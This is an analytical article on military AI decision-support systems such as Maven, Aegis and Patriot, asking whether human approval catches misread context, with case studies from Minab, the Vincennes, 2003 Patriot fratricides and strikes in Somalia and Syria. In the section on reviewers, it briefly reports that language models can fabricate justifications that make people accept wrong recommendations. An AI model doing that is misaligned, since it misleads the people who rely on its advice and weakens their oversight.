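# Military AI that only recommends: does human approval catch misread context?

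## What a recommending system does and how context gets misread

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and gives a person information or a recommendation, but does not act itself. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, for example to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer versions use machine learning to search drone video, satellite images and intercepted communications for things that may be worth attacking. The US company Palantir built the best-known one, the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence feeds and manage targets. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability in June 2026 (NATO,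 2026).

Armed forces usually present such systems as recommendation-only, meaning that a person must approve a proposal before anyone acts on it. The arrangement is appealing because software that cannot fire cannot kill anyone by itself, and the person approving has common sense, training and legal duties that the software lacks. That person is expected to refuse an absurd proposal.

Human approval can catch some mistakes, but only if the reviewer can recognise them. US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 because of outdated target coding, according to press reports of a preliminary military inquiry that Just Security summarised. A reviewer who checked the strike against that coding would have found nothing wrong. How often human approval stops an attack when the system, or the data behind it, has misread the situation depends on where the misreading enters and what people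 at later stages can see.

### From collection to assessment

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on joint targeting, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The phases may overlap. NATO's cycle is much the same. Within those phases, a single target goes through roughly the following steps.

The process starts with collecting data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepts. These produce far more material than analysts can look at, and software has made its most obvious difference here. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts then confirm or correct the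 labels.

The next step is target development, which turns intelligence into a documented target with a location, function and expected civilian harm. Analysts open an electronic folder for each candidate and fill it with intelligence, planning and legal information. Software can help by finding patterns across thousands of detections or answering questions about documents. Function needs particular care, because the coordinates can be exact while the record of the building's use is years old.

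A commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion on targets that carry a high risk of "mischaracterization" or that may serve both civilians and the military. This step is called vetting, and the agencies' answers do not bind the commander. *JP 3-60* advises against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases. This is a defensible way to ration experts, but a target whose file is wrong and looks ordinary is unlikely to be sent for vetting.

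Validation is the check, before a strike, that a target still matches its file and that forces may lawfully attack it. Under *JP 3-60*, a board compares the candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and adds it to a target list if it passes. If the board compares only the file with the rules and doesn't check the site again, it can reason correctly from an outdated file and conclude that a building is a lawful naval target years after it stopped being naval.

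Legal and civilian-harm review uses two more tools. Staff keep a continuously updated no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. Trained personnel also estimate the civilian harm a weapon would cause at a particular site. Under the manual, that estimate cannot be the only basis for a decision, and the most sensitive cases go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Both tools protect only civilians whose presence someone has recorded.

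The commander then approves a prioritised list. Staff summarise each target file for the planners who assign forces, so people close to the strike may see less of the evidence than the people who built the file. *JP 3-60* gives the intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if a long time has passed since validation. Maven can rank the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. Sensor feeds on that screen also support the assessment after the strike, which is too late to protect anyone at the site but can correct the record for the next strike.

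Fleeting targets take a shorter route, called dynamic targeting, in which analysts may not characterise the target in the same detail before the attack.

"Human approval" therefore covers several different acts. An analyst approves a label, a board approves a file, a commander approves a list and an operator orders a strike. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) write that people and machines across the field interact at many linked stages, and that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. They classify systems as descriptive, predictive or prescriptive. A descriptive system can do as much damage as a prescriptive one if its description is wrong and everyone at later stages relies on it.

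### Recognition errors and context misreadings

A recognition error is a mistake about what an object is, such as taking a van for a missile launcher. Machine-learning systems are prone to these errors in conditions unlike their training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts this weakness near the top of its list of cautions for commanders. A sharper image, a second sensor or an experienced analyst can often settle whether the object is a van.

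A context misreading is a mistake about what an object, person or action means in its setting, even when the system or the analyst has correctly detected and located it. For example, either may correctly identify a van and its location but be wrong about what the van is for. A better picture may not correct that mistake.

A building's use can change while its walls and roof look much the same, as when a barracks becomes a clinic or an army sells off part of a base. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes the school as a site that had changed in ways the intelligence record did not reflect.

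Some systems infer a person's role from whom they know. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly ran machine learning over records from Pakistan's mobile phone network. It scored people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. They add that these scores were probably only one part of how the US identified targets. But a journalist who interviews militants, or a driver who carries them without knowing who they are, could match a courier's pattern for innocent reasons. Checking the calls would not expose the mistake, because every call in the record would be genuine.

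Ordinary behaviour can look hostile to someone who expects hostility. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the people watching mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations to attack. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the US Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a part. Better video might well have helped, and the case shows that poor visibility and misinterpretation can occur together. But even a perfectly sharp picture of a man loading containers into a car doesn't show why he is loading them. Prediction has the same problem. CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from forecasts of human behaviour, for which nobody has accurate models.

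Finally, civilians may be missing from the record. Suppose three families have moved into the basement of a command post. The target is correctly identified, but the estimate of civilian harm is badly wrong. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), treats the unidentified presence of civilians as a separate cause of casualties from misidentifying the target. *Mistakes in War* (2024) makes the same distinction among US counterterrorism errors. The distinction matters for review because a check that only confirms the target would not detect the families.

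People often misread context without AI, so a fair test of a recommending system compares it with people. For *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, analysts at CNA, a US defence research organisation, reviewed more than 2,000 instances of civilian harm from 20 years of military operations and found 12 pathways to harm. An earlier CNA study by Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, describes a pilot who attached information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces there. CNA's analysts argue that AI could prevent some of these errors by drawing attention to civilians whom planners have missed.

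### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information independent of the system's, time to use it, and the authority to refuse.

Independence is the hardest to supply. A second analyst who opens the same folder adds attention but no new facts. Those must come from elsewhere, such as imagery taken that week, a source who knows the street, or a public map with the school's name on it. The system's explanation of its own recommendation does not count as independent evidence. CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

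The strongest argument for the software is that it saves time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, said that before it his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the gathering, analysts could spend far longer on each target. CSIS therefore concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That is true only if commanders use the saved hours for review, and they may prefer to pursue more targets or cut staff. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the older cell had drawn on more than 2,000. This leaves far fewer people to notice that something is odd, and they may be subject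 to automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

People with formal authority to refuse a strike must also be able to use it in practice. An agency analyst who doubts a target during vetting can express the doubt but cannot stop the strike. The commander can stop it, but *JP 3-60* cautions that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire target list ineffective and force planners to find a different set. The caution is militarily sensible, and it means that the commander has to weigh any vague unease about one building against a plan that many people have already built.

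None of the three conditions can make up for the lack of another. A commander with full authority and plenty of time will still approve an outdated file if nothing outside the file contradicts it.

### Counting the errors that survive

A simple formula shows what is at stake in the reviewer's performance. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share of them that are wrong, and c the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that human review stops. The number of wrong recommendations that survive review is then

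W = N × e × (1 − c)

The figures below are invented. In the slow campaign, a staff considers 100 recommendations. In the fast one, better software produces 1,000 and makes half as many mistakes per recommendation.

| Campaign | N | e | Wrong before review | c | Survive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 10% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Fast, same reviewers' skill | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
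| Fast, better review | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 92% | 4 |

In the fast campaign, five times as many errors get through, even though the software is twice as accurate and the reviewers are as good as before. To bring that number back to four, the reviewers would have to catch 46 of the 50 wrong recommendations while handling ten times the load. A tenfold rise in N is plausible. According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system.

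A defender of the fast campaign could fairly reply that each strike has become less likely to hit a wrong target. If reviewers pass every sound recommendation, about 2.1% of approved targets are wrong in the fast campaign (20 of 970), against about 4.3% in the slow one (4 of 94). Whether the software has increased total harm then depends on whether the extra 876 strikes would have happened anyway, by cruder means and over a longer war. The formula doesn't show this, or how many people each error kills. It also doesn't measure how many sound recommendations reviewers reject, so a reviewer could reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything.

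The greater difficulty is that c averages over very different kinds of error. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the fast campaign are recognition errors, of which reviewers catch 30. The other ten come from an outdated record that the reviewers also rely on, and they catch none of those. The overall catch rate is 60%, as in the table. Even if better images and more training let reviewers catch every recognition error, the other ten would still get through. These improvements therefore can't raise the catch rate above 80%, well short of the 92% the campaign needs.

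This is why c is close to zero when the reviewer and the system rely on the same wrong record. This can happen even when someone knows the record is wrong. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged the changes at the Minab site in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. A reviewer who consulted only the database could not have found the warning.

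## Automated advice on warships and missile batteries, 1988–2003

At Minab the official record was wrong, and a reviewer who relied on it could not have known. On the US cruiser Vincennes in July 1988, the ship's computers held accurate data, but the crew still shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, crews of the Patriot, a US Army air defence missile, made the opposite mistake. They believed screens that falsely showed enemy missiles, and destroyed two friendly aircraft. Both cases happened long before armed forces used machine learning to find targets.

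### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis tracked the aircraft, and people decided what it was and whether to fire. On the morning of 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns had jammed, and the crew turned the ship so hard to keep the other gun aimed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

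Meanwhile, an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Airliners shared the airfield with military jets, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

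| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 nautical miles away, with a transponder code in the mode that civil aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, climbing, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
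| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire; warnings by radio continue |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, still climbing | An operator starts to report falling altitude; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet at impact | Several operators later remember about 7,800 feet |

The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the Airbus on his screen as it left the airfield. A separate readout then briefly showed a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. But that readout did not follow the selected aircraft. It kept showing signals from around Bandar Abbas until someone changed the area by hand, and the investigators thought it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

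The crew, not the tracking computer, attached the military code to the Airbus. One of them then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers were watching. Anyone who looked up for confirmation saw a colleague's guess on the same display as the radar's measurements.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the team informed about air tracks, repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously fitted the data to that belief. Fogarty also thought it possible that he had simply confused altitude with range, which was falling.

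The large screens could not show live altitude, so nobody could see at a glance that the report of a dive was wrong. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. He explained afterwards that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

The mistake also affected people's memories. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the investigators matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the plane had been diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his account with Fogarty's findings.

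About seven minutes passed between detection and impact. Fogarty estimated that the captain had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was coming within ten miles. The captain spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

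### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. It gives the case as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting sound automated advice because it comes from a machine.

The official investigation does not support this version, because Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew therefore had no such identification to reject. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that people still had to work out an aircraft's type, and that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it. Its operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on radar. The transponder code was in the mode that airliners use, but military aircraft can use it too, and Iranian ones had done so.

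The Aegis data were accurate. They showed a steady climb and no military code, which pointed away from an attack. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the computer's data alone. But the investigation does not describe anyone doubting Aegis because it was a machine. The identification supervisor believed an electronic readout too readily, and the air-warfare officer relied on his colleagues instead of checking his screen.

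It is uncertain whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner, and the senior officers disagreed. Crist thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the crew would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for them and was ignoring their warnings.

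The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, and some of his crew took it for a regular airline flight. This is only a partial test, because the Airbus was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not in the gun battle, so its captain had an easier decision. He also took into account that an F-14 was poorly suited to attacking ships and that the aircraft was giving off no hostile radar signals, and the Vincennes had detected none either.

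Taking an airliner for a fighter is a recognition error. Judging by Crowe's argument, the crew made it worse by misreading the context, because they treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. Accurate tracking data could not show why the pilot had not replied. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency. The ship's warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing.

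### The Patriot losses of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Only the semi-automatic mode limits Patriot to recommendations. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 losses.

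In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. With about one minute to decide, they queried the object's transponder, got no reply and fired.

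The battery's firing mode remains unclear. The ministry's summary does not name it, and uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was poorly connected to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The summary describes a crew deciding to launch, which sounds like human authorisation, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic.

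The software classified the Tornado as a missile because of the way it was flying and because it did not answer a transponder query. The software's rules for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like an enemy missile, does not answer a query, and the British board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had failed without its crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. With better contact with headquarters, the battery's crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was returning. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed.

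US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules and the training among the causes.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Hawley writes, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic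 missile, locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's public summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on an important point. In that version, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, their matching reports made them "increasingly confident", and the centre then ordered the launch. Neither account gives the time available to decide.

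If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the tactical director did not know or had forgotten that making the launchers ready amounted to approving an attack. If Central Command is right, it failed because the second radar's confirmation was worthless. If the same interference fooled both radars, their agreement would have increased confidence without adding evidence.

### Why the crews trusted the system

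Patriot's record in the war justified some of that trust. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot units engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none did any damage. A crew that stopped to question each warning might have let one through.

But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Patriot crews shot down two of those aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. These two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, a rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls unacceptable. When real threats are so rare, a worrying share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false, and the operator sees only the alarms.

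The Army had not prepared its crews for this. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the information never reached operator training. He describes training that consisted largely of drills and a culture of "trusting the system without question". The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

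After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This made another such accident much less likely. But Hawley argues that it effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can approve a shot, though luckily no more missiles came.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

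Psychologists already had a term, automation bias, for what Hawley saw in the Patriot crews. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) credits Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with introducing the concept, which grew out of aviation research. In Mosier and Skitka's account, people let the machine's output replace their own search for information, even though they may still be capable of judging the evidence.

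This produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. A targeting officer who assumes that a building is not a school because no warning appeared would be making an omission error, even though the result is a strike. Requiring a person to approve each proposal gives them a chance to avoid a commission error, but it does not alert them to a missing warning.

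Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied both kinds of error in simulated cockpits in the late 1990s. In one experiment, published in 1999, volunteers carried out a flight task, some with only their instruments and some with a computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce a problem, the volunteers using it made omission errors, missing events that those without it tended to notice. When it gave a wrong instruction, many made commission errors by following it, even though their training and the accurate instruments in front of them gave them the independent evidence a reviewer needs to reject it.

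A later medical study gives a rough idea of how often experts make commission errors. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one that the AI had suggested. This figure excludes mistakes the experts would have made anyway, and it does not cover omission errors.

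Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent in the experiment, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Other studies disagree on whether hurried people rely more or less on automation. The Vincennes fits this mixed evidence. The captain was watching the gunboats, and the men watching the aircraft noticed mainly information that suggested an attack, so stress did not simply make the crew rely more or less on the machine.

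### Why steadily accurate automation gets less scrutiny

A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low. A plausible reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds an error when the aid is steadily accurate, so people check less and get little practice at recognising mistakes. An aid that is visibly wrong from time to time keeps people checking. The variable aid is also less accurate on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of predictability from that of accuracy.

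Armed forces still have reason to prefer more accurate software, even if its reviewers are complacent. Suppose, using invented figures, that one aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and alert reviewers catch 60 of the errors. A second aid also makes 1,000 recommendations, but only 10 are wrong, and its complacent reviewers catch none. The second aid lets through 10 errors, compared with 40 for the first, but a commander who counts on its reviewers as a safeguard is mistaken.

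The remaining errors may also be the ones that most need a person to catch them. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, so operators had to handle those. He came to think that people are very poor at supervising a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

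The official remedies differed accordingly. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control and oversight, with the displays and training to support it. After the Vincennes, Fogarty and Crowe asked for altitude to be shown on the large screens, and Fogarty also asked for a readout that followed the selected aircraft. A general instruction to doubt the machine might have saved the Tornado, but on the Vincennes the tracking data were right, and a more sceptical crew could have ignored them just as easily. A specific habit would have helped there, such as reading the altitude from the console before repeating a report that the aircraft was diving. That takes a few seconds, so even an officer with less than a minute could have done it.

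## Project Maven and drone video, 2017–2021

Aegis and Patriot worked from radar tracks, but Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, applied machine learning to drone video. The hard part of reviewing drone video is noticing one person or vehicle in hours of footage. According to CSIS, no one reviewed some of the footage from Iraq and Afghanistan.

The Pentagon keeps the project's budget secret, and much of the public record comes from one book, journalist Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), which draws on hundreds of interviews she conducted. In his review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises its neutrality but acknowledges that the military may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

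### From drone footage to a box on the screen

The project grew out of a demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This was enough to persuade Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

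To build such a model, people mark the objects in many still images, and the software adjusts itself until its marks match theirs. People had labelled 150,000 images for Maven by December 2017, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. The trained model then examines new video frame by frame and marks anything that resembles a person or a vehicle. An analyst looks at the mark and decides what the object is and whether to report it. The mark shows where an object is and what kind of thing it may be, but not who is in a vehicle or where they are going.

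Maven first sent its models to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Somalia appealed partly because a failure there would upset few people. The first results were poor, and the operators disconnected the model, which Manson writes "may as well have been in a closet". It processed each still separately, so it could detect a man in one and miss him in the next, which made the marks flicker on and off. It also marked far too much.

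*Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, gives examples of the mistakes. The early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Recognition errors like these are the easiest to catch because the analyst is watching the same video and can see the mistake, so they mostly just take up the analyst's attention.

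Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts in Somalia. Together they adjusted how the software displayed its marks. For example, a solid blob over a man could hide a weapon on his shoulder, while a box around him would leave it visible. Later, during a live raid, the model marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. Operators could reasonably accept that error rate when Maven was only helping them watch the video, because dismissing a false mark takes a moment and missing an armed man could get someone killed. But the same error rate would be unacceptable if anyone treated the marks as confirmed.

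Google supplied some of the early models and was expected to build a map display for them. Its employees protested in 2018 when they learned of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Its models stayed in use in Afghanistan under the contract, which ran into 2019, and then under another company. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

Cukor persuaded Palantir to build the display instead, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. Until then, users had seen Maven's marks in the software they already used to watch drone video. They had to look elsewhere for other information, sometimes at paper printouts from terminals in different locations. The new system put video, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. The Pentagon later added language models to it.

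A single map makes it easier to check a video detection against another kind of evidence, such as an intercepted call. It can also show a years-old record next to live video, so users need to see how old each item is.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

If better detection reduced mistakes, civilian deaths per strike might have fallen where the military first used Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked for this effect by comparing the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, using data from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them.

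| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. That part is less certain, because the shares in the table amount to about nine strikes that harmed civilians before December 2017 and a little over 30 after. With so few cases, chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

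Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's part in civilian harm across enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Shabibi states more firmly that nobody has produced evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that, although other changes could have hidden a small benefit.

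The most important of those changes came in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", as The Intercept (2019) reported. Previously, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the new directive put Somalia under the same rules as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which made "a huge difference". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role.

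The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived. Airwars' "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. Splitting the data at both March and December 2017 would be a better test. If deaths per strike rose in the spring and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second jump in December would be harder to explain without Maven, but it would still be weak evidence because the operators at Baledogle at first unplugged the software.

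Strike numbers are also hard to interpret, because both software meant to find more targets faster and rules meant to permit more strikes would be expected to increase them. According to a news story archived by News Sniffer, air power in Somalia had been growing steadily since before Trump took office.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars combines local and US news, military statements, other groups' research and Somali social media. *Appendix A* (2023), an annex published by a human rights institute at UCLA's law school, drew 329 likely US strikes from the Airwars data, of which the military had claimed 245. Someone else had to judge whose aircraft carried out the other 84, which is not easy in Somalia. The same archived story describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes there between January 2016 and October 2017. Only 14 were US-supported, and the UN attributed most of the civilian casualties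 to Kenyan forces.

The military's own figures are no better a guide. US Africa Command tracked seven reports that attacks in the first half of 2019 had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians, but acknowledged no civilian casualties for the whole year, according to The Intercept (2020). According to Airwars (2018), it also denied for a year that an April 2018 strike near El Buur had killed civilians, before admitting it. A Pentagon inquiry accepted that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). If that finding is right, the woman and child were killed even though every required human check took place.

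### The van at Barisha

The Somalia counts don't show what happened between a detection and a decision to fire, but a case from Syria shows a little of it. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

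Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat survived but lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He says they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press and knew nothing about the raid.

The US military's June 2020 assessment instead classed the men as "unlawful enemy belligerents" who had shown hostile intent by driving on after warning shots. The broadcaster NPR sued for the document, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports the findings.

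According to the assessment, troops saw the van at 11:26 pm as it approached a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched the van drive 165 metres without trying to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit the van when it kept going.

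NPR calculated that at 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At that speed, the van would have been driving towards the troops for about 25 seconds before the shots and would have needed about another 25 seconds to reach them, so there was probably time for an earlier warning. The troops had fired two volleys near the village at the start of the raid to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends didn't see them.

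The other evidence against the men was thin. A pilot reported a second explosion from the van and took it as a sign of weapons, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. Officials withdrew an early claim that someone in the van had fired. The military found no weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). An analyst recommended a top-secret annex listing any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

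The reviewers apparently never spoke to Barakat. They also gave less weight to photographs of the wreck because the files lacked data on when and where they were taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by a member of Airwars' staff, points out that social media companies automatically strip such data from images. The military had never asked for this data in its 93 earlier requests to Airwars for more information.

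After NPR's reporting, Central Command opened a second review to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. The review was "nearing the end" in 2024, according to Connecticut Public's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). The military has never released the result.

Nobody disputes the van's existence or location. If Barakat's account is true, the detection was right and the people who acted on it misread the context. Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, thinks this happened, and his reading is more convincing because the official evidence is weak. The troops took the van's approach as a threat, and then its failure to stop as confirmation.

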